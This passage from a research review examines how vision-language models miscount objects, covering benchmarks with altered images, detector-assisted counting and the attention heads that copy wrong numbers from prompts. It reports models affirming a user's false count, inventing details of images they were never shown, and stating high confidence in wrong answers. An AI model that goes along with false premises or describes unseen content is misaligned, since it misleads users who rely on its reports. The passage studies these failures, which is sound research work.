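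People may also disagree about whether to count an object in a photograph when it is half hidden behind another. Synthetic scenes avoid this because the program that draws them sets the number of objects. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, generated 272 images with between 1 and 60 dots or other shapes, and arranged most of them in a near-regular grid, at random or in clusters. They summarise each model by a counting range, the largest number of dots up to which its exact-match accuracy stays at or above 80% on a smoothed curve. This range is easy to interpret but does not measure whether a model can recognise a partly hidden object, and the same models all did worse on photographs with 8 to 80 objects.

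### GroundCount: how far help from outside the model goes

*GroundCount* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on PhD and tried to improve their counting without changing their activations. Without added text, accuracy averaged 69.8% on counting questions, compared with 84.8% for objects, 85.6% for attributes and 78.2% for positions. Only the sentiment questions, whose answers are partly a matter of opinion, were about as hard as counting. If the models count and compare as described above, 69.8% would correspond to an exact match of about 40%.

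The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last three columns are for counting, and the detector column gives the result without misleading text.

| Model | Objects | Counting | With plausible text | With contradictory text | With detector list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 89.6 | 67.4 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 74.9 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | 88.5 | 74.7 | 67.6 | 52.0 | 81.3 |
| R-4B | 87.9 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 44.2 | 79.9 |
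| Qwen3-VL-2B | 87.7 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 53.3 | 75.6 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 70.3 | 64.0 | 54.0 | 41.3 | 62.5 |

Contradictory text lowered counting accuracy by 16 to 34 points and left three of the models below 50%. On balanced questions, a score that low means the model often followed the text against the image. The plausible sentence lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points.

Chen and colleagues say that accuracy fell more steeply on counting than on any other question type, but their results only partly support this. With contradictory text, it is true of four of the five models if sentiment questions are excluded. In the fifth, Molmo2, accuracy on attributes fell further, from 85.2% to 15.1%. With the plausible sentence, R-4B lost 11 points on attributes and only 4.3 on counting.

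All five models counted better on the AI-generated images, with accuracies between 79.8% and 87.9%. GroundCount attributes this to the images' cleaner layouts. With 124 questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 6 points either way. Not every image is as strange as the mode's name suggests, either. One of PhD's examples asks whether a camel has one hump, which is true of any dromedary. VLMBias and CounterCount, covered in the next section, test unusual numbers more thoroughly.

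As a fix, the team ran each image through YOLOv13x, an object detector that draws a labelled box with a confidence score around each object it finds. They turned the boxes into lines of text such as "bowl 1 lower-left: 0.95" and appended these to the question. Four of the five models gained between 6.2 and 7.5 points, and InternVL3.5 lost 1.5. For Ovis2.5, the best of them, the error rate fell from 25.3% to 18.7%, a relative reduction of 26%. It also answered faster, in 7.8 seconds on average instead of 10.0, because it used fewer tokens checking and rechecking the image. With 5,688 questions, gains of this size are much larger than the sampling error.

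But the detector now does much of the counting. YOLO alone answered 72.8% of the questions correctly in a tenth of a second, and its accuracy was higher than that of three of the five unaided models. Ovis2.5 with the list scored 8.5 points higher than YOLO alone, so it contributes something, perhaps by correcting the detector's mistakes. Molmo2 with the list scored only 2.1 points higher than YOLO, and InternVL3.5 with the list scored lower.

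The benefit also depends on the list having few false detections. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 added false detections to the list, and Ovis2.5's score fell 15.0 points, to below its unaided score. Leaving out the positions lowered the scores of Molmo2 and Ovis2.5, the two models that had gained most from the list, and raised those of the other three. More elaborate versions that fed the detector's internal features into Ovis2.5 and retrained parts of the system reached at most 78.0%, or 78.2% when combined with the text list.

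These gains of 6 to 7 points on yes/no counting questions are a reasonable comparison for the activation interventions in later sections, though they require running a second small model. GroundCount does not include a transfer test. PhD's photographs come from COCO, on which YOLO detectors are usually trained, so the list may be less accurate for other images and objects.

Jia and colleagues tried to improve counting without supplying outside knowledge. They let nine models place numbered tags on the image, look at the result and add any missing tags before giving a count. On photographs with 2 to 10 objects, only Qwen3-VL-32B clearly improved, from 65.6% to 78.9%, and on photographs with 8 to 80 objects no model did. Models that placed their tags inaccurately tended to do worse. In the crowded photographs, the models that could place tags well mostly failed by skipping objects. Gemini 3.1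 Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects and tagged only about 4 twice.

Labels that someone else has placed seem to help more. Sina's *AI数不清楚自己画过的三角形* (2026), a press summary of a study from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba's DAMO Academy, describes a test in which models count one type of shape among several. Printing a number beside every shape raised accuracy by 6.0 to 17.5 points, and weaker models gained the most.

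The same summary reports that Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes in an image correctly 96.5% of the time and classified single cropped shapes with 95.9% accuracy, but counted one class of shape correctly only 72.0% of the time. These figures don't quite support the summary's conclusion that the model sees well and loses track of what it has counted, because classification errors alone could produce a similar result. If a model classifies each shape with 95.9% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all the shapes right in an image of eight only 0.959⁸ ≈ 72% of the time. The gains from printed numbers are better evidence that the model loses track, because the numbers don't change the shapes themselves.

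### Counting in 2026 frontier models

Jia and colleagues tested nine models, seven of them closed, for their October 2026 paper. For six of the nine, the table gives the exact-match percentage when the model simply answers with a number, along with the counting range on dots. PixMo-Count is a collection of photographs with few objects per image, while the photographs in FSC-147 have many.

| Model | Dots (1–60) | PixMo-Count (2–10) | FSC-147 (8–80) | Counting range |
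|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100.0 | 88.9 | 52.0 | 150 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 92.2 | 51.0 | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 24.0 | 20 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.0 | 66.7 | 12.0 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.0 | 62.2 | 11.0 | 6 |

The two Gemini models are far ahead, and Grok 4.5 does no better than an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each column is based on only 50 to 100 images, so gaps of a few points mean little, and the counting range of 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 50. The models also ran at low reasoning effort. Step-by-step reasoning raised Grok 4.5's score on PixMo-Count from 58.9% to 76.7%, but it reduced the counting range of Gemini 3.7 Flash from 150 dots to 80, because on large arrays the model often split the image into regions, estimated each one and added up the estimates.

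Deng and colleagues tested more than 20 models in July 2026 on HoloCount, whose 2,480 questions cover 20 kinds of counting, including comparisons and exclusions. The open model Qwen3.5-397B had the highest average exact match at 76.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash (74.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (74.7%). Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the best at counting densely packed symbols, with 49%, while most open models scored below 10%.

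Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst of all the models on 250 questions about objects that are not in the image. The correct answer is always zero, and it gave that answer only 55.2% of the time, compared with 96.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Deng and colleagues suspect that training for detailed description makes a model reluctant to say that an object is absent. Another possibility is that the smaller models are more inclined to answer zero, which would raise their scores on these questions. Either way, a model's accuracy can differ between objects that are present and objects that are absent, and a single average hides that difference.

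Counting is harder still in video. *CountVideoBench* (2026) tests models on counting stationary objects of a single class. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact count in 27.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 25.7%. The open model LLaVA-Video-7B did about as well, at 26.8%.

None of these three studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, and none uses PhD or the MME count subset. The counting scores of the strongest 2026 models therefore cannot be compared with the yes/no scores that intervention papers report for small open models.

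These benchmarks also score only the answer. PhD, MME and HoloCount do not compare the probability a model assigns to a number with how often that number is right, and the confidence scores in GroundCount come from the detector. Four of the five models became more accurate, some only slightly, when those scores were removed from the list, so the models did not make good use of them.

The closest evidence on whether models can detect their own miscounts comes from refusals. In *CountVideoBench*, NVILA-8B gave a number for every video and was right 6.6% of the time, while LLaVA-Video-72B answered 69.1% of the questions and got 14.1% of the total right. Its refusals also varied with the number of objects. A model that declines crowded scenes may be detecting some of the questions it would get wrong, but about 80% of the counts LLaVA-Video-72B gave were still incorrect, if the benchmark treats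 a missing answer as wrong.

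## VLMBias and CounterCount: counting when the number is unusual

A model can give the right number without counting, because many numbers are easy to guess. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) reported in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "2" was the correct answer to 39% of the questions beginning "How many" in VQA, a large 2015 set of questions about photographs. They asked people to find, for each question, a second photograph that resembled the first but had a different answer. A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2018), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the questions so that the usual answers to each type differ between the training and test data.

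Rebalancing works for the number of dogs in a picture, since photographs of three dogs are as easy to find as photographs of two, but it does little for the number of legs on a dog, which is almost always four. On ordinary photographs, a model that recalls "four" scores the same as one that counts the legs. VLMBias and CounterCount distinguish recall from counting by altering the image.

### VLMBias: one leg or stripe too many

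Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, built VLMBias from 1,392 images in seven groups. For the animals, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known species, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The team kept the 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals whose extra leg was clearly visible, each at three sizes. Image generators also altered car and shoe logos, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. For flags, chess pieces and game boards, scripts made one small change, such as removing a star or adding a row. The other two groups are optical illusions and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours. The counting questions are neutral ("How many legs does this animal have?") and, unlike many of PhD's, never suggest a wrong number.

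Five models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered images. On the benchmark itself they averaged 17.05%. The optical illusions raise that average, because they are yes/no questions on which the models scored 50.9%, about what guessing would give. The table shows the average percentage of each kind of answer for the other six groups.

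| Group | Correct | Usual number | Another wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1 | 94.1 | 3.7 |
| Logos | 6.1 | 93.0 | 0.9 |
| Flags | 9.3 | 88.9 | 1.8 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 | 67.9 | 5.8 |
| Game boards | 2.3 | 93.5 | 4.3 |
| Patterned grids | 22.4 | 43.5 | 34.1 |

In the first five groups, which alter something familiar, the models were right 9.2% of the time on average, and they gave the usual number in about 96% of their errors. The paper's headline figure of 75.7% is a share of all answers, right and wrong, across the seven groups. In the grids, the "usual number" is the one the surrounding cells suggest. The team invented these patterns, so a model cannot have memorised them, but it can still fill in a cell from its neighbours.

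People can count the legs on the altered animals accurately if they have time to look. Among 78 volunteers, those who saw each picture for two seconds counted correctly on 93.8% of the altered images. Those who saw it for only 0.2 seconds were correct on 50%, and they gave the usual number, such as four for a dog, much more often, which is the same error the models tend to make.

The models were also badly calibrated. Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet how confident they were in their answers. Their average stated confidence was 91%, but only 18% of the answers were correct. Across five runs, the most frequent answer to a question came up 93% of the time, so repeating the question and checking for agreement would not have exposed many of the errors.

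### What prompts, tools and pointing changed

Telling the models to answer only from what is visible raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Writing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped shoe, lowered average accuracy by 4.5 points.

Access to tools for cropping and zooming raised o4-mini's accuracy only slightly, from 23.2% to 25.1% on the largest version of each image. It used the tools on about 30% of the questions and was right on 51.6% of those. The model chose when to use them and may have chosen easier cases, so it might not reach 51.6% if it always used them. Even when it used the tools, it was right on only 8.3% of the animal questions.

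Removing the background had a much larger effect. Vo and colleagues cropped the animals to their legs, cut the logos out of their scenes and redrew the abstract images without their familiar surroundings. Accuracy across the seven groups rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Some of this gain may come from making small details larger, but tripling the width of the uncropped images raised accuracy by only 2.9 points.

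Some models trained to point at objects did far better on the animals. Moondream-2B returns a coordinate for each leg, and counting those coordinates gave the right number 74.4% of the time. Molmo-72B was right 90.1% of the time when it pointed. So the extra legs are visible enough for a VLM to find. However, Moondream got none of the patterned grids right. GPT-5, a newer general model, reached 30.7% overall. It was right on 84.7% of the altered chess sets but only 4.8% of the animals.

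### CounterCount: matched pairs of images

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) contains 554 pairs of images, each showing the same subject with a usual and an unusual number of some part. An image generator made a photorealistic picture, such as a cat with one tail, and then edited it to change that number while keeping the pose, lighting and background. People checked every pair. The set covers 379 subjects, including rabbits, aeroplanes and logos, and most of the numbers are small. It has no yes/no questions, because the models' bias towards answering "yes" would distort the results. The main test offers four numbers to choose from, and another version asks the model to complete a sentence with its own number.

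Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones in the multiple-choice test. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models chose the usual number for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of the errors were the usual number. That share would have been about a third if the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. The models also gave the usual number on 39.3% of the questions when they had to supply the number themselves, so the listed options don't explain the result.

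The models include several from 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images (96.9%) but got 47.5% of the altered ones right, fewer than the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). A score on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence of whether a model counted. The effect of model size seems to depend on the models and images. In VLMBias, the larger versions of two open models gave the usual number more often than the smaller ones, but in CounterCount, accuracy on altered images rose with size in every open family except Gemma-3.

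The 49.5% is much higher than the scores on VLMBias, but the two tests differ in their models, question formats and edits. VLMBias usually changes a number by one, while CounterCount also includes larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads. Models gave the usual number more often when the edit removed parts, as with a three-legged dog (64% to 67% of cases), than when it added them (22% to 36%).

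Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question left accuracy almost unchanged, so the wording doesn't seem to trigger the usual answer, and the models must recognise the parrot from the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this by blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy on the altered images by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts raised it by the same amount. Step-by-step reasoning added 3.8 points in the four models they tried it on. With all three changes, the models gave the usual number less often, but none brought average accuracy close to human accuracy.

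### Turning up the attention on the counted parts

Attention heads give each earlier token a score and convert these scores into shares that add up to 100%. Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention the last token, which produces the answer, paid to the visual tokens covering the altered part. In Qwen3-VL-8B it paid 35.2% more when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, and in Gemma-3-4B 19.6% more. They then increased this attention directly. If z is the score that a head gives to a visual token, the new score is

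z + log α for tokens covering the counted part

z + log β for all other visual tokens

Adding log α multiplies the token's weight by α before the shares are worked out. Suppose a head gives 5% of its attention to the legs, 45% to the rest of the picture and 50% to the text. With α = 3 and β = 1, the legs' share becomes 15/(15 + 45 + 50) = 13.6%. With β = 0, the head receives nothing from the rest of the picture, and the legs' share becomes 15/(15 + 50) = 23.1%. The intervention changes only how much of each token's information the head copies, and adds no information to the visual tokens.

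The team changed only the 5%, 7% or 10% of heads that best distinguished the counted part from the rest of the image. They tried each percentage with two values of α, with and without masking the rest of the image, and kept the best of these twelve settings for each model. Across 14 open models, accuracy on the altered images rose by an average of 3.3 points, and the share of usual answers fell by 4.0 points. Since the error rate was about 50%, the accuracy gain reduced errors by roughly 7%.

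This gain is small considering how much help the models got. People had drawn boxes around the altered parts by hand, so the method was given their location, which it would not have for an ordinary user's photograph. Choosing the best of twelve settings for each model also favours the method. The paper therefore treats the gain as an upper-bound diagnostic, not as a ready-made fix. The result does show that some errors can be reversed without changing the image or the model's weights. The two-sentence warning produced a larger gain, though its average includes two closed models.

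### Answers with no image at all

In CounterCount the models use the picture at least to recognise the subject, but models sometimes answer questions without one. For *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models without the images. The frontier models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing image without any sign of doubt over 60% of the time on average. When the team added instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

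Such answers can also be right. On six established benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average with the images removed. Those correct answers include lucky guesses as well as answers based on clues in the text. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions that the study treats as having four options each, GPT-5.1 got 47.9% right without images and 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Guessing alone would give 25%, and after subtracting that from both scores, GPT-5.1 kept about 45%, which is still a lot for questions designed to require an image.

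GPT-5.1 generally did worse when told that the image was missing and that it should guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model that assumes an image exists uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing, though they acknowledge that they haven't identified the internal mechanism. Removing only the questions a model answers correctly when told to guess will therefore probably leave others that it can answer without the image. Their method removes every question that any of the compared models gets right with the image simply left out. About a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks remained.

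Their benchmarks don't concentrate on counting, but the same check applies to it. If a model says "four" with or without the picture of a dog, its correct answer on an ordinary photograph is no evidence that it used the image, though this doesn't prove that it ignored the image either. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a later study that looks in a model's activations for answers that don't rely on the image, treats the comparison only as a proxy, because the output alone cannot show whether a model used the image. An answer of "five" on the altered image is stronger evidence that the model used it, because that answer is very unlikely to come from memory.

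### WhatIfVis: a direction between image and memory

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, had already built steering vectors that push a model towards either its prior knowledge or what the image shows. Using pictures such as a blue strawberry, they found that the models' predictions began with the usual answer and moved towards the image in the middle and later layers. The final answer generally matched the image for these pictures, but it often doesn't when the question is about a number.

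In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of conflict between image and memory, using a benchmark called WhatIfVis. Its 3,049 altered images concern colour, size, weight, number, or place and time. The model gets each question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. For a five-legged horse, the correct answers are "5" and "4". An example counts as correct only if the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the other answer under both instructions. A model that always follows the image or always follows memory scores zero, and random choice scores 25%.

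Six open models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters averaged 14.7%. They tended to answer from the image on questions about colour and size, but from memory on questions about number, weight, and place and time. Their paired score was close to zero on number and weight.

The team then looked for a direction v in the activations that represents the choice between image and memory. They first fine-tuned each model to follow the two instructions, using only the questions about place and time. They located the layers where the choice happened by copying activations between runs, and learned v there. The finished intervention works on the unmodified model, without any instruction in the prompt. At the last token position, it replaces the activation h with

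h − (h·v)v + k·v

where k is one fixed number for "follow the image" and another for "follow memory". This combines projection with addition. It removes whatever reading along v the question produced and puts the same reading in its place every time.

The average paired score rose from 14.7% to 37.7%. A random direction at the same layers gave 5.9%, so the learned direction matters. Fine-tuning the weights gave 52.7%. The team set the intervention strengths using questions about place and time, so the other four kinds of question test transfer. The average covers all the kinds, so it does not show how much counting improved.

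The fine-tuning results suggest that counting is a hard case. Scores for colour, place and time approached 80%, while the score for number rose from near zero but remained well below the others. Li and colleagues say this is because counting requires inference beyond directly visible features. An activation direction that makes a model rely on the image can improve counting only if the model has computed a count from that image.

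They also report evidence that information about the extra leg reaches the model's last layer. They trained a decoder on ordinary photographs to redraw an image from the visual tokens in that layer, then gave it the tokens for VLMBias animals. People who counted the legs in the redrawn pictures found the altered number in 93% to 98% of them, although the three models whose tokens were used had answered almost none of the questions correctly. This makes it unlikely that the encoder loses the leg. But people did the counting, so a different test is needed to show whether the models' activations contain the count itself.

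### When there is no usual number

A rival explanation is that VLMs can't keep many similar objects apart, so they fall back on the usual number. Plain shapes can test this because they have no usual number. According to Jia and colleagues, earlier studies found VLMs accurate up to four or five objects and worse beyond that. *GeoScope* (2026), a paper on satellite images, summarises related findings that models underestimate large numbers and favour round ones such as 5 and 10. A preference for round numbers is also a prior, but it concerns numbers in general rather than a particular object such as a dog.

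In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), four models counted overlapping circles and pentagons. All four counted five circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well with five pentagons, and all four struggled with six to nine shapes of either kind. The paper suggests that familiarity with the Olympic logo, which has five interlocking rings, may explain the higher scores on five circles. If so, those scores came partly from memory, and the pentagon scores better measure how well the models counted overlapping shapes.

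Accuracy depends on the kind of scene as well as the number. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that models counted simple shapes reliably when a picture contained only one type, but failed badly when a picture mixed two or more. There is no usual number of triangles among circles for a model to recall. It has to match each shape with its type and include it once, which researchers call the binding problem. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) also treats counting as a binding problem, and tested images with 10 to 20 target objects. Its counting-specific prompting, part of a method that adds simple visual structure to images, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on flat scenes from 12.0% to 38.8%. The gain is consistent with the idea that part of the problem is keeping track of the objects, though most answers were still wrong.

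Vo and colleagues compared how well one small model, LLaVA-OneVision with a half-billion-parameter language model, counts animal legs and plain shapes. It was right 49.7% of the time on pictures of four- and five-legged mammals, because it answered "four" for nearly all of them, and 65.5% of the time on pictures of four or five plain rectangles. Accuracy was therefore about 16 points higher without the familiar animal, but the model still got about a third of the rectangle pictures wrong. A classifier trained on the model's activations made almost no errors on the same pictures, so the model's errors there came more from failing to use the visual information than from failing to receive it.

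CounterCount mostly uses small numbers to keep this limit out of the results. Small numbers don't remove it completely, and Alzahrani and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Anh, Irawan and Vo, *Counting to Four Is Still a Chore for VLMs*, for errors even at small counts. In their own data, accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the true number was two to 20% when it was seven or more, but showed no such decline on ordinary images. This is consistent with models recalling the usual number and counting poorly when they can't rely on recall, since eight is no harder to remember than two. But models may also have stronger priors about subjects with many parts. They gave the usual number for 73% of the altered insects and other bugs, and for only 9% of the altered houses.

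If defaulting to the usual number were the only cause of wrong counts, any fall in usual answers should bring an equal rise in correct ones. The table compares these two changes for three of the experiments above and for another test by Vo and colleagues. In that test, the model first saw a four-legged and a five-legged animal, both correctly labeled, and then a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Figures are percentages of all answers, and the last column divides the rise in correct answers by the fall in usual ones.

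| Change | Usual number | Correct | Rise as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterCount, warning, 16 models | 39.1 → 34.3 | 49.5 → 53.8 | 90% |
| CounterCount, blurred surroundings, 16 models | 39.1 → 34.3 | 49.5 → 53.8 | 90% |
| VLMBias, no background, five models | 75.7 → 35.1 | 17.1 → 38.1 | 52% |
| VLMBias animals, examples and hint, GPT-4.1 | 79.7 → 30.4 | 9.5 → 60.8 | 104% |
| VLMBias animals, examples and hint, o4-mini | 97.3 → 13.0 | 0.2 → 8.3 | 10% |

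GPT-4.1's apparent recovery may not reflect counting, because 68 of the 91 animals have five legs, as did the unusual example. A model that copied the example's answer and said "five" every time would score 75% without counting. o4-mini's result is harder to attribute to a prior, because the model almost stopped giving the usual number but gave some other wrong number 79% of the time.

A prior toward the usual number explains why errors on familiar subjects concentrate on that number, why a missing leg is easier to overlook than an extra one, and perhaps why five circles are easier to count than five pentagons. It doesn't explain the failures on pentagons and mixed shapes, or o4-mini's wrong answers other than the usual number. Explaining those requires some limit on the ability to tell objects apart or add them up. An intervention that only weakens the prior can therefore make a model give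 the usual number much less often while most of its counts remain wrong.

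## Prompts that state a wrong number, and the attention heads that copy it

A wrong number can also come from the user. The GroundCount tests showed how much contradictory text hurts counting, but not whether the models could count the same objects without it. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) first asked three open models of about 7 billion parameters (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro) to count the objects in photographs from CountBench. For each model, they kept only the photographs it counted correctly. They then gave the model prompts that overstated the count by 1 to 5, such as "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three.

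A script takes the first number that the model affirms in a reply of up to 75 tokens. If that number is N + k, the reply counts as a prompt-induced hallucination. A model that describes four flowers when the image shows fewer is doing more than following instructions, because the prompt says "in the image" and the models often invent details for the extra objects. Given an image of two pairs of leggings, for example, Qwen2-VL described a pink pair, a patterned white pair and a third pair in plain white.

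### Where the models give in

With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count. They repeated the false number in about 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was too high by only one. Above four objects, Rudman and colleagues report that the models repeated the false number in nearly 80% to 90% of cases and almost never gave the true count, whatever the offset k. In another test with much larger offsets, models described a picture of nine cats as showing fifty-nine.

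This description fits LLaVA-OneVision least well. It gave the true count in reply to 45.7% of all the misleading prompts, but only 44% of the pictures it had counted correctly show two to four objects, so it must have given the true count for some larger groups too. It also corrected very large offsets more often than the other two models did.

The models' confidence falls over the same range. When asked only "How many?", they give the true count a high probability up to four objects. From five upwards, that probability drops and the neighbouring numbers become more likely. A model that gives 9 a probability of 0.4 and 10 a probability of 0.3 will answer "9" correctly, but the small gap gives it little basis for rejecting a prompt that says 10. This weakens the paper's claim that the errors don't come from perception, because some of the "correctly counted" photographs may have been close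 guesses, although close guessing can't explain the fifty-nine cats.

Across individual prompts, the correlation between these base probabilities and agreement with the false number was 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. The positive sign makes sense if these are the probabilities of the stated number. Squaring the correlations shows that a linear relationship accounts for 21%, 14% and 1% of the variation, so confidence is a modest predictor in the first two models and almost useless in the third. The number of objects may explain part of the relationship, since larger groups have both lower confidence and more false agreement.

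### Finding the heads

Rudman and colleagues suspected attention heads because heads move information between token positions, and earlier work on text-only models had found heads that copy. *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, by Yuan, Cao and colleagues, had already described a small set of "false premise heads" in text-only models.

To test a head, the team used mean ablation. If the head's output at position t is the vector H(t), and the sequence has T tokens, they compute

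μ = (H(1) + H(2) + … + H(T)) / T

and replace H(t) with μ at every position. The average comes from the same prompt and image, whereas Neo and colleagues averaged over 50,000 images. Suppose a head outputs (2, 0) at three positions and (2, 8) at the fourth, where the 8 carries the number from the prompt. The average is (2, 2). After ablation all four positions hold the same vector, so the later layers can't tell from this head where the number was. In a real sequence, hundreds of visual tokens share the average, and the number's contribution becomes very small. The first entry, which was the same everywhere, stays intact.

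The team ablated one head at a time and scored each by how often its removal made the model switch from the false number to the true one. Ablating the best head switched 49.0% of the answers in LLaVA-OneVision, 38.9% in Qwen2-VL and 31.2% in Janus-Pro. The scores fell quickly down the ranking, and ablating Qwen2-VL's tenth-ranked head switched only 5.5%.

They then ablated the top 1, 3, 5 or 10 heads together and kept the number that worked best for each model. Ablating ten heads worked best for LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro, raising their success rates to 83.1% and 77.9%. For Qwen2-VL, three heads worked best, with a success rate of 67.1%, and five did about as well. With ten heads ablated, Qwen2-VL's success rate fell to 3.4%, which Rudman and colleagues attribute to interference with text generation in general.

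### What the ablation changed

The table shows percentages before and after the ablation. The first three columns are averages over k = 1 to 5 for misleading prompts, and "Neither" is 100% minus the other two. The last column is accuracy on the plain "How many?" question.

| Model | False number | True count | Neither | "How many?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6 → 1.4 | 45.7 → 77.8 | 11.7 → 20.8 | 76.9 → 81.2 |
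| Qwen2-VL | 56.5 → 3.2 | 37.7 → 70.7 | 5.8 → 26.1 | 78.5 → 79.3 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 → 10.2 | 30.5 → 70.9 | 5.4 → 18.9 | 80.3 → 79.4 |

Agreement with the false number fell by 97%, 94% and 84% in relative terms. The increase in correct counts was 78% of the drop in agreement for LLaVA-OneVision, 62% for Qwen2-VL and 75% for Janus-Pro. The rest shifted to "neither", meaning replies with no number or a different wrong one. For Qwen2-VL, the paper's separate figures on replies that contain a number imply that after ablation about 10% of replies gave no number and about 16% gave a different wrong one, up from roughly 2% and 4%. So the model almost always stopped repeating the user's number, but about a quarter of its replies didn't give the right count.

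The single-head scores are evidence against the possibility that removing any part of the network would disturb the copying as much, since heads outside the top ten switched even fewer answers. Ordinary counting did not get noticeably worse either. Out of 437 "How many?" questions, LLaVA-OneVision answered 19 more correctly after ablation and Janus-Pro four fewer. But the benefit is narrow, since all three models still miscounted about a fifth of the photographs when the prompt did not suggest a number.

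Rudman and colleagues also measured how ablation changes the probability of the true count when the prompt states the correct number, such as "Describe the 3 cats" for an image of three cats. The "How many?" question can't test whether the ablated models ignore correct numbers, because it contains no number to copy. In LLaVA-OneVision, the probability of the spelled-out number fell by 18%. In Qwen2-VL, the probability of the word fell by 32.6% while that of the digit rose by 13.6%, a net loss if these are percentage points. In Janus-Pro, probability shifted the other way, from the digit to the word. A lower probability doesn't necessarily change the final answer, but it suggests that the heads also help the models use correct information from the prompt.

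### The same photographs for choosing and testing

Rudman and colleagues do not say whether they used separate photographs to choose the heads and to measure the result. The single-head scores all fit fractions of 298 prompts for LLaVA-OneVision, 383 for Qwen2-VL and 372 for Janus-Pro, so the team probably ranked the heads using only some of the misleading prompts, but nothing indicates that they reserved the rest for testing. They also chose the number of heads based on the outcome. The results in the table are therefore best read as calibration results rather than a held-out test.

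Luck alone can't explain these figures. An attention head with no influence would not switch 146 of 298 answers from the false number to the true one. It's unclear how much smaller the effect would be on new photographs, but a fall from 42.6% to 1.4% could shrink somewhat and still be large.

The last column of the table, accuracy on "How many?", covers all the photographs of two to nine objects, including the ones the model got wrong. If it covered only photographs that the model had counted correctly, it would start at 100%, but LLaVA-OneVision starts at 76.9%. The appendix breaks this model's accuracy down by number of objects, and those percentages correspond to 336 correct answers on 437 photographs of two to nine objects, which is 76.9%. The same calculation reproduces the starting figures for the other two models.

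If the team filtered the misleading prompts, as they say, then the models could have answered every one correctly, and the ablated LLaVA-OneVision's 77.8% is still 22 points short. If these averages also include miscounted photographs, the repair was nearly complete, because the ablated model reaches only 81.2% when asked directly. The appendix doesn't settle which is true, because its total of 3,437 prompts is seven for each of CountBench's 491 photographs, so it was also counted before any filtering.

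A related study, *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), did use separate examples to select heads and to test them. Its questions presuppose an object that is absent from the image. To score each head, the researchers took its activation from a run with a neutral question and patched it into the run with the false-premise question, using 256 training examples. Heads whose replacement made the false answer less likely counted as "driving" heads. The researchers then set these heads to zero and tested five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on other examples.

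Hallucination fell in all five models, by 4.6 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B (30.5% to 25.9%) and by as much as 26.2 points in InternVL3-8B (69.0% to 42.9%). The relative reductions were 15% to 49%, much smaller than the 84% to 97% for counting. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed the rates. The reductions may be smaller partly because the examples were held out, but the models, the kind of false statement and the method of choosing heads also differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the reduction Rudman and colleagues reported comes from reusing their photographs.

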